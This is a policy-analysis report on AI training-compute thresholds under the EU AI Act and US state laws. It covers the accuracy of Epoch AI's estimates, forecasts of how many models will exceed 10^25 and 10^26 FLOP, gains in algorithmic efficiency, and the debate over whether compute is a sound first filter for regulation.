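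Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. Another model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. No model that was really above 10^25 was estimated below it, though there were only a handful of these. As training methods improve, newer models get the same scores with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will tend to overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

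Epoch gives each entry in the database an error band meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" estimates are good to within a factor of three either way, "likely" ones to within ten, and "speculative" ones to within about 31. Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because it relies on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Taken literally, the band around GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 would run from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The list of models above 10^25 gives the same estimate a less pessimistic label, "low-precision".

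By comparison, the Commission asks providers for estimates accurate to within 30%. Providers can manage that because they have the training logs.

### Models near the line

Many models are so close to the threshold that even the narrowest of Epoch's bands is wide by comparison. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, 14 are estimated at 3 × 10^25 or less, so an error of a factor of three could put them at or below the threshold. The band is probably too wide for models whose developers published both the parameter count and the amount of data. But six models are estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 or less, and even a small error could put those below the threshold.

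| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Inflection | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer's own figure |
| Inflection-2.5 | Inflection | 1.0 × 10^25 | The developer's comparison with GPT-4, adjusted upwards |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and a cloud company's prices |
| Metabrain | Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
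| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |

Inflection-2 is on the list because Epoch includes models at exactly 10^25. The AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25, so a provider that reported exactly that figure would fall outside it. Inflection-2.5's developer disclosed that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute. Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2 and so presumably took at least as much compute. That is a reasonable guess, but the developer could have improved its methods and trained a better model with less compute.

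Epoch estimated the compute used to train Mistral Large by dividing the known training cost by the rental price of chips from Scaleway, a French cloud company. If Mistral paid 15% more per chip-hour than Epoch assumed, it got 13% fewer chip-hours, which would put the model below the threshold.

The list may also be too short. Epoch names 22 other models, including the video generators Kling and Seedance, that it believes are below 10^25 but that could be above it. If all 22 were above it, the list would grow from 33 models to 55. Epoch labels only nine of its 33 estimates "high-precision".

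None of the six models in the table comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so errors in estimates near the threshold mostly affect smaller or later developers. This group's growing share caused the composition effect in the last section. Without the six models, the share of the list from outside the three leading companies would drop from 14 of 33 (42%) to 8 of 27 (30%). Two researchers with different rules for doubtful cases would therefore find different composition effects in the same set of developers.

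### Twelve models or more than thirty

In the spring of 2026, two articles on the Tech Jack Solutions blog credited Epoch with incompatible counts of models above 10^25 FLOP. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (April 2026) gave 12 and attributed the count to an Epoch "April 2026 Frontier Compute Report". *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (May 2026) gave more than 30 and described this as a jump from 12 in under two weeks, perhaps because Epoch had changed its method.

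Such a jump is inconsistent with Epoch's published numbers, since Epoch had already identified more than 30 models in June 2025. The May article has other problems. It acknowledges that it has no working address for its source, and it credits Epoch with finding that frontier training compute grew 44-fold a year from 2023 to 2026, while Epoch's own figure is about fivefold. A third article, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026), took the "30+" second-hand from an outlet called The Wire. That figure is consistent with Epoch's old total and may simply repeat it. The origin of the 12 is unclear. Epoch's list has 12 developers, so someone may have counted companies instead of models, but nothing in the articles confirms this. Neither number is a reliable count for 2026.

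### Database counts and legal coverage

Even a perfect count of models above 10^25 would differ from the number that the AI Act covers. Epoch's list is worldwide, while the Act applies to models that a provider puts on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Aramco's Metabrain, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra are covered only if somebody offers them in the EU, which Epoch does not record. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch estimated its compute, and it keeps models after their providers retire them.

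Whether a model counts as general-purpose is a smaller problem at present. A model trained for one narrow task can use a lot of compute without being general-purpose. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, used so much compute for its time that Epoch AI excluded it when calculating growth trends. Epoch searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The three video generators on the list, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, turn text into video and so fit the Commission's rough test for general-purpose models.

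The Commission and Epoch also count compute differently. The Commission's total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but Epoch records fine-tuning in a separate column. Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would cross the EU threshold if Alibaba had used more than 2.1 × 10^24 additional FLOP on fine-tuning and synthetic data. This difference is most likely to affect reasoning models, because developers train them further after the main training run.

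The legal count can include other companies' fine-tuned versions that Epoch's database leaves out. Epoch counts every variant of Llama 3.1 405B as one model, but a version that passed the Commission's one-third test would legally count as a separate model.

Undisclosed compute is probably the largest gap in outside counts. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. In October 2024, its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models known to be above 10^23 FLOP and another 94 that probably were. Providers have to give the Commission information they do not publish, so its records should eventually be better than outside estimates for the models they cover.

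Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, issued before the duties began, explain how providers should notify it, but neither they nor the consolidated text of Article 51 names any notified or designated model. Even a list of every notified and designated model would omit a model whose provider wrongly believed it was below the threshold, until the Commission found out and designated it.

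## Forecasts of how many models will be above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of models stops in mid-2025, so any count of the models above the thresholds in 2027 or 2028 has to be a forecast. Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published one in April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Epoch AI published another a month later using a different method, and a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) contains a third. All three groups expect the number of models above a fixed threshold to rise steeply, but at different rates.

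### From total compute to a count of models

Kumar and Manning estimate how much computation the AI industry will do each year and how much of it will go to training. From this they estimate how many models of each size would be trained, rather than simply extending the past count. They fitted the method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database and left out 2024 because Epoch was still adding models from that year.

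They had two estimates of how fast the industry's total computation grows. The compute that went into training the models in the database grew 6.3-fold a year. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress, has total AI computation growing 3.4-fold a year, because companies install more chips, the chips get better, and AI takes up a larger share of them. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, a choice they call subjective:

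(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assume that training models for public release takes 40% of this computation in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models for users, and other work.

To spread the training compute over models of different sizes, they use a formula that fits every year from 2017 to 2023 fairly well:

A = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, A is the share of the year's training compute used for models of that size or smaller, and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest receive a tenth of the compute, and models within a factor of ten of the largest receive the other 90%.

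The last input is the largest run's share of each year's training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute in the database for 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50%, with a middle value of about 16%. Their simulation then drew random models of each size until the compute ran out and counted those above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

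| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Each cell gives the median cumulative count across the 1,000 runs and, in brackets, the range that contains the middle 90% of the runs.

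The largest run's share of training compute has a strong influence on these numbers. With k at 1, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run is roughly

n ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.316 × s) ≈ 2.85 ÷ s

where s is the largest run's share and 0.316 × s is the size of a typical model in this group, as a share of the year's total. If the largest run takes 50% of the compute, there is room for 5 such models. If it takes 5%, there is room for 56.

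By the same reasoning, the next group down, between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest run, contains as many models as the group above it, because it has a tenth of the compute and its models are a tenth of the size. If each factor of ten contains 15 new models a year and the largest run grows fourfold in a year, the gap between 10^25 and the largest run widens by 0.6 of a factor of ten (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6), and about nine more models cross the threshold than in the year before. The medians imply increases close to this, with 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total therefore rises by more each year, but its growth rate falls from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028.

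### How many of the covered models would be new

For a before-and-after comparison, the share of models that are new matters more than the total number. Of the 77 models above 10^25 FLOP in the median forecast for the end of 2026, 23 already existed at the end of 2024. The other 54, or 70%, would be newer. This share is 65% at the low ends of the two ranges (18 models in 2024 and 51 in 2026) and 77% at the high ends (27 and 119), so it is much less uncertain than the total.

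The American state laws use the higher threshold and start later, but the turnover is similar. The median count of models above 10^26 was 7 at the end of 2025, the day before California's law took effect, and is 24 a year later, so 17 of the 24 (71%) would have arrived during the law's first year. Those 24 models would already be above the threshold when the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. By the end of 2028 there would be 81, of which 57 (70%) would have arrived after those two laws took effect.

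These counts include models that developers have since withdrawn, so the real turnover is higher. If developers had withdrawn 11 of the 23 oldest models by the end of 2026 and none of the newer ones, 54 of the remaining 66 models, or 82%, would have been released after 2024. Developers also withdraw some recent models, which would lower this share slightly.

### Counts relative to the largest run

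New models distort a comparison only if they differ from the old ones, for example because they are further behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning provide a way to check this by also forecasting how many models would exceed frontier-connected thresholds, which regulators would set relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing run.

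From 2025 to 2028, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with 90% ranges spanning 6 to 35 across those years. The medians are 6 to 8 a year within a factor of about 3 (half an order of magnitude) and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 32 (one and a half orders).

These medians imply that about 14 of the 22 new models above the fixed 10^25 threshold in 2025 (64%) would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. In 2028, 15 of 48 (31%) would be, so most newly covered models would be more than a factor of ten below the largest run.

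The stable count of 14 to 16 largely follows from the assumptions. Total compute does not appear in the formula for n, and Kumar and Manning draw s and k from the same ranges every year, so the count cannot change much however fast training runs grow. Past counts varied more, with 7 models in the database within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI does not assume a constant number, and its three scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 and 56 notable models in that range.

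### How the method does on past years

Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the database. All the actual counts fell within the 90% ranges. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2022, for example, the count was 29 and the range was 19 to 60. They call this considerable evidence that the ranges for future years will hold too.

The test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method was fitted partly to data from the same years, 2020 to 2023. The count of models above 10^25 FLOP was also zero in three of those four years. In 2023 it was 4, and the method gave a median of 4 and a range of 0 to 5. The paper also drew the largest run's share from a different distribution in the test than in the forecast. Using the test's distribution in the forecast lowered the median for 2028 from 165 to 137.

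Other choices change the forecast about as much or more. The 2028 median is 150 if the historical growth rate gets a tenth of the weight instead of a quarter, and 195 if it gets half. The biggest change comes from an attempt to correct for the smaller models that Epoch's notability filter leaves out. Setting k between 0.5 and 0.7, which allocates more compute to smaller models, raises the median to 359. The 90% ranges in the main forecast do not account for this selection effect.

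Two further tests have identical results in the paper, so at least one set of results must be wrong. In one test, training takes 70% to 90% of all compute, and in the other, k is between 0.7 and 0.9. The results probably belong to the first test, because they show 46 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, twice as many as the main forecast, whereas an even lower k gives only 19. Epoch had counted only 24 such models, which is a reason to doubt that training takes so much of the total.

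### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI first forecasts the compute used in the largest training run. It extrapolates the developer's spending on chips (roughly tripling each year), the computing a dollar buys (growing 1.3-fold) and the length of the run (growing about 13%). Together, these multiply to roughly 4.4-fold growth a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth in Epoch's median scenario. Epoch then forecasts how many notable models developers will publish each year and distributes their compute below that of the largest run in the pattern it has observed since 2010, with a few models near the top and many far below.

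In the median scenario, about 10 models are above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028. Epoch also describes two scenarios that it considers plausible extremes, but doesn't assign them probabilities. In the conservative one, companies finish the computing clusters they are already building but don't build larger ones because progress is disappointing. In the aggressive one, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy.

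| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models published in 2030 | Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 528 |

Epoch reduced the spending in the last two scenarios after calculating how much electricity they would require. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone in 2030, which is around the highest forecast Epoch found for all AI uses combined. Epoch considers this plausible but unlikely.

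Epoch tested its method on years that it had left out of the fitting data, which is a harder test than Kumar and Manning's. Using data up to 2022, it forecast the number of new models in 2024 at four thresholds, and its forecasts were off by 5 models on average. Using data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. For comparison, about 20 models passed 10^25 in 2024. The test covered only part of the method, because Epoch extrapolated the trend in compute directly instead of deriving it from spending and chip prices.

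### Why the forecasts differ

The two median forecasts for the 10^26 threshold are close at first and then diverge. Kumar and Manning forecast 7 models above it at the end of 2025, 24 at the end of 2026 and 47 at the end of 2027. Epoch AI forecasts 10, 30 and 80 for the same dates, if its "by 2028" means the start of that year.

One reason is that Epoch's largest run grows about 21-fold from 2025 to 2027, while Kumar and Manning's total training compute grows only about 13-fold because they cut training's share of compute in 2027. The other reason is that, below the largest run, Kumar and Manning have about the same number of models in each tenfold range of compute, whereas Epoch has more models in the lower ranges. As the largest run grows further above 10^26, the threshold reaches the part of Epoch's distribution where most of the models are.

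The two forecasts are not independent, because both use Epoch's database of notable models and share its omissions. Neither accounts for the effect of regulation, so if developers deliberately stay below 10^25, fewer models will exceed it than either forecast suggests.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, written by outside experts and published by the JRC in 2025 (not the 2024 paper with the same main title), uses Epoch's data to project the number of models above 10^25 for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Its aggressive projections put hundreds of models above the threshold by 2026, but the chart caption gives a range of 25 to 2,007 models. The upper figure does not fit with "hundreds" and may be a misprint, so it is not safe to cite without confirmation from the JRC. The lower figure is below the 30 models that Epoch had already counted in April 2025.

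### The forecasts against the counts since

For 10^25 FLOP, the forecasts look reasonable so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch AI's count at the time was 24, though they had set the size of that year's largest run to match GPT-4o. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models, already more than the low end of their range for December. Nine more models in the second half of 2025 would have brought the total to 42, close to their median of 45.

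The count above 10^26 is less informative. Three models have published estimates above that line and eight listed models have no estimate, so the true number in mid-2025 was probably between 3 and 11. This is also Kumar and Manning's 90% range for the end of that year. The data cannot show whether their median of 7 or Epoch's 10 was closer.

The largest training runs may be arriving later than forecast. Epoch AI earlier projected that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, but the first one it identified, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch forecast that the first models above 10^27 would appear about a year after the first above 10^26, which would be early 2026. According to Epoch, the largest known run as of September 2026 was still Grok 4, which used about half of 10^27. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of two models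 above 10^27 by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, although their range includes zero.

If large runs really are rarer than forecast, it seems more likely that developers are using their chips for other things than that they are short of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, close to the 4.1-fold growth that Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before they commit to long and expensive runs. It adds that Grok 4, which xAI trained on more data than any earlier model, was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because it lacked the other companies' better training methods.

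Larger runs may also exist without a public estimate, and the two explanations have different consequences for the state laws. If developers are running fewer large training runs, the set of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly than forecast, and a before-and-after comparison will be easier to interpret. If they are only disclosing less, the set is growing as forecast, but outside researchers cannot see most of it.

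## What a fixed amount of compute buys as training methods improve

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a fixed amount of compute, but researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. A model just above the threshold in 2026 can therefore do much more than one just above it in 2023. It is also further behind the leading models, because the largest training runs have grown.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

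Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. If a result that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year takes 3 × 10^24 the next, efficiency has tripled.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from about 231 language models on standard collections of text, published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token, and fitted this formula:

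L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

One way to measure progress in training methods is to model a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, as a function of its "effective" numbers of parameters and training tokens. These are the real numbers multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same size and data, the difference counts as an improvement in methods. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 3-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate leaves out improvements made after pre-training, such as better fine-tuning.

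Loss is a long way from what regulators care about. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead. Developers' models outgrow most tests within months or a few years, so the researchers combined 38 tests and 179 models on one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The researchers then related capability to training compute, F:

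C = k × ln F + b

The number k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, met this condition, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

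The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. The first Llama family implies a 5-fold yearly gain, the second 4-fold and the third 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the third family's result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Training methods may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that gains depend heavily on the scale of training. At a performance level that takes a transformer (the design behind today's language models) about 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over LSTMs, an older type of network. If the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would have been tens of thousands-fold. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 compute levels,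 on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If progress comes in jumps like this, an average of 3-fold or 6-fold a year is a poor guide to any particular year.

### The same threshold three years apart

If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one of 3³ × 10^25 = 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. That is about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. The table shows how much the result changes with the rate of improvement.

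| Yearly gain in efficiency | 2023 equivalent of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 | FLOP needed in 2026 to match GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 in 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the bottom of the 2025 range) | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold (the 2025 central estimate) | 2.2 × 10^27 | 9.7 × 10^22 |

If training efficiency grew 3-fold a year for three years, a developer could match GPT-4 with less than a tenth of the compute at the EU threshold. At 6-fold a year, it would need slightly less than the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses in its rough test for general-purpose models. At 50-fold, the top of the range, it would need only 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip can do more than that in a week. It is not credible that a single chip could train a GPT-4 in a week, so efficiency cannot have grown that fast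 over three years.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown. When OpenAI released GPT-4, 10^25 FLOP was about half the compute of the largest known run. It is now about a fiftieth, because the largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

On the 2025 capability scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units a year at a fixed amount of compute, while the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year. Over three years, the capability of models trained at the threshold would rise by 0.9 units, nearly as much as the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best models would gain 1.65 units, so models at the threshold would fall another 0.75 units behind. The estimate for fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and at the top of that range models at the threshold would almost keep pace with the best ones.

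With k at 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, as much as better methods add in 1.3 years. At the slower 3-fold rate, better methods would take about 2.1 years to add that much. A model trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP should therefore be about as capable as a model trained one to two years earlier at the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### Models that beat larger ones

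Efficiency estimates are averages, and individual models can differ from them greatly. The best-known example is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its predecessor because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training covers all improvements made to a model after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. The publication Transformer notes that each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap as large as a typical year's progress.

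GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and it improved at least as much as that increase predicted. The prediction comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, in which the blogger tmychow used eight text-only Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how scores rise with compute when methods barely change. Similarly, on the capability scale, tenfold compute should have added 0.39 units, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 higher than GPT-4. But the two models came out almost two years apart, and better methods should have added another 0.6 in that time. GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4 but worse than smaller models that had benefited more from post-training, including OpenAI's own o1-mini, which scored 2.16.

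DeepSeek's models show how little compute a strong model can take. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How to update if pre training is dead*, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, two of the leading open models of mid-2025, each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. The arithmetic for DeepSeek's model, which has 37 billion active parameters and which the post assumes DeepSeek trained on 15 trillion tokens, is

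6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek could have used almost twice this amount of additional compute on post-training and stayed below the threshold. The post puts GPT-4.5's pre-training at 100 to 200 times the DeepSeek figure, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The blog's tenfold ratio implies only about 2 × 10^26, so these outside estimates are rough.

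Distillation can lower the compute total further. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, says it could bring a model nearly as capable as its parent below 10^25 FLOP. The 6-fold estimate excludes distilled models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a personal computer reach the capabilities of the best models in less than a year, so in practice a capability does not stay exclusive to models above a compute threshold for long.

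A developer can also improve a model after the main training run with little additional compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Fine-tuning a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train would bring the total to about 9.1 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold, but the model could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

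Training compute does not include inference, the computation done when a model is used. A model can use extra inference to improve its answers, by writing out a long chain of reasoning first or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Gains from any one technique level off, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it. Counting inference towards a threshold would be complicated, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model.

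### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) used similar cases to argue that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper predates most of the examples above. Sara Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, when she published it.

Hooker's first piece of evidence was a public leaderboard of open language models. The average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer doubled in two years, from 38.59% to 77.15%, and more and more large models scored below the best small one. Falcon 180B scored lower than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of its parameters. Hooker attributed the change to cleaner data, distillation, instruction tuning and similar techniques, most of which add little or no training compute. She also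 expects a new architecture to replace today's networks at some point, which would make any threshold based on the old relationship between compute and performance useless.

She argues that even if methods stopped improving, nobody could say which dangerous abilities appear at 10^25 FLOP. The scaling laws that link compute to performance reliably predict only the loss. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others have improved erratically. Researchers often have fewer than 100 models to fit a curve to. None of the policies that set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP justified that number over a higher or lower one.

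Her statistical argument is the most relevant to a fixed threshold. Fixed cutoffs work well for quantities such as birth weight, whose distribution is roughly bell-shaped and changes little from decade to decade. The distribution of training compute is heavily skewed and changes quickly, so a cutoff that is right one year is likely to be wrong soon after.

Hooker also doubts that capability is the right measure of risk. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short version of her case for policymakers, compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire.

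### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They defend its use only for picking out the models that regulators should look at more closely.

In their view, a crude test should trigger only light or provisional duties. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the regulator, evaluate the model and take a few precautions, such as protecting it from theft. The evaluation results should then determine which further safeguards the model needs, and the developer should be allowed to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. This would limit the damage when the threshold catches a harmless model.

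Measures that predict risk better than compute are unsuitable for the first step. A regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation can make its model do badly on a test without making it less capable. Cutting training compute, by contrast, normally does make the model less capable. Training also costs more as compute increases, so a threshold exempts most start-ups and universities, and a cloud provider can check how much compute was used without seeing the model or its data.

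Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. They argue that algorithms improve gradually across the whole field, and that no single developer can use these improvements to dodge a threshold at will. They also expected post-training to bring only incremental gains, too small for a model to "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Larger models often benefit more from the same techniques, which would help preserve the ranking of models.

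Cohere grants that compute is quantifiable, that outsiders can verify it and that many of its proponents know it is imperfect. But critics such as Hooker object to using a compute threshold as a first filter, because models below it never reach the second, better test. As small models improve, the filter misses more models that deserve scrutiny, while scarce regulatory staff spend their time on large models that may be no more dangerous.

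### How both arguments have held up

Some of Hooker's objections are now out of date. She wrote that no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold and that the EU's 10^25 threshold would affect only a handful, but by mid-2025 Epoch had counted 33 models at or above 10^25. Her complaint that the rules did not explain how to count compute was fair in 2024, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines addressed much of it for the EU.

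Her leaderboard evidence is also weaker than it looks, because it compares numbers of parameters, and compute depends equally on the amount of training data. A small model that beats a large one may have been trained with more compute. By the 6PD formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 0.4 trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23.

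The defenders' predictions have held up less well. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern. Grok 4, the largest known training run, only ties with OpenAI's o3 on the capability scale, at 2.51. Claude Opus 4, at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, scores 2.26, below the much smaller o4-mini at 2.47. These rankings are not definitive, because the scale leans towards mathematics and reasoning and tends to underrate Anthropic's models on coding. Developers have since released more capable models, but outsiders cannot tell whether those took less compute than Grok 4.

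Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute also looks dated. They gave it partly because fine-tuning used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. But OpenAI's scale-up for GPT-5 was in post-training. The EU and California count post-training compute, so their totals hold up better than a count of pre-training compute alone.

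It is harder to judge whether anyone has "leapfrogged" a generation. The o1-mini result suggests so, but OpenAI has not published the compute used for that model, so the size of the leap is unknown. The Llama comparisons support the narrower claim that more compute still produces more capability when the methods are the same.

Most of this evidence is compatible with using a compute threshold as a first filter, provided that the threshold is low enough or regulators can add models below it. The EU has a lower threshold and the power to designate models below it. The American state laws have neither, and because GPT-5's training compute is uncertain, outsiders cannot be sure that a 10^26 threshold covers it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before the state adopted its law, recommended against using training compute alone and suggested that it might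 work best as an initial filter. It also warned that improving algorithms could force very frequent updates. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some researchers support compute thresholds if governments implement them well, others would avoid them, and others accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk.

### What a constant threshold leaves uncontrolled

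The drift matters for a before-and-after comparison even if the first filter works as intended, because models trained with similar compute in different years can differ in both capability and rank. Suppose a researcher tries to compare like with like by including only models trained with 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and 2026. In 2023 this group included GPT-4, the most capable model of its day. In 2026 it includes models that are probably much more capable than GPT-4 was but well behind the leaders, and some come from companies new to training at this scale.

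A researcher comparing covered models from two different years may find that the later ones help testers with a dangerous task more often, even if developers take the same care as before, because models at the threshold have become more capable. She may also find that a smaller share had external testing, because a model far behind the leaders attracts less outside interest and may have a smaller safety budget. Including training compute in a regression does not remove either effect, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has the same value for that variable in both years.

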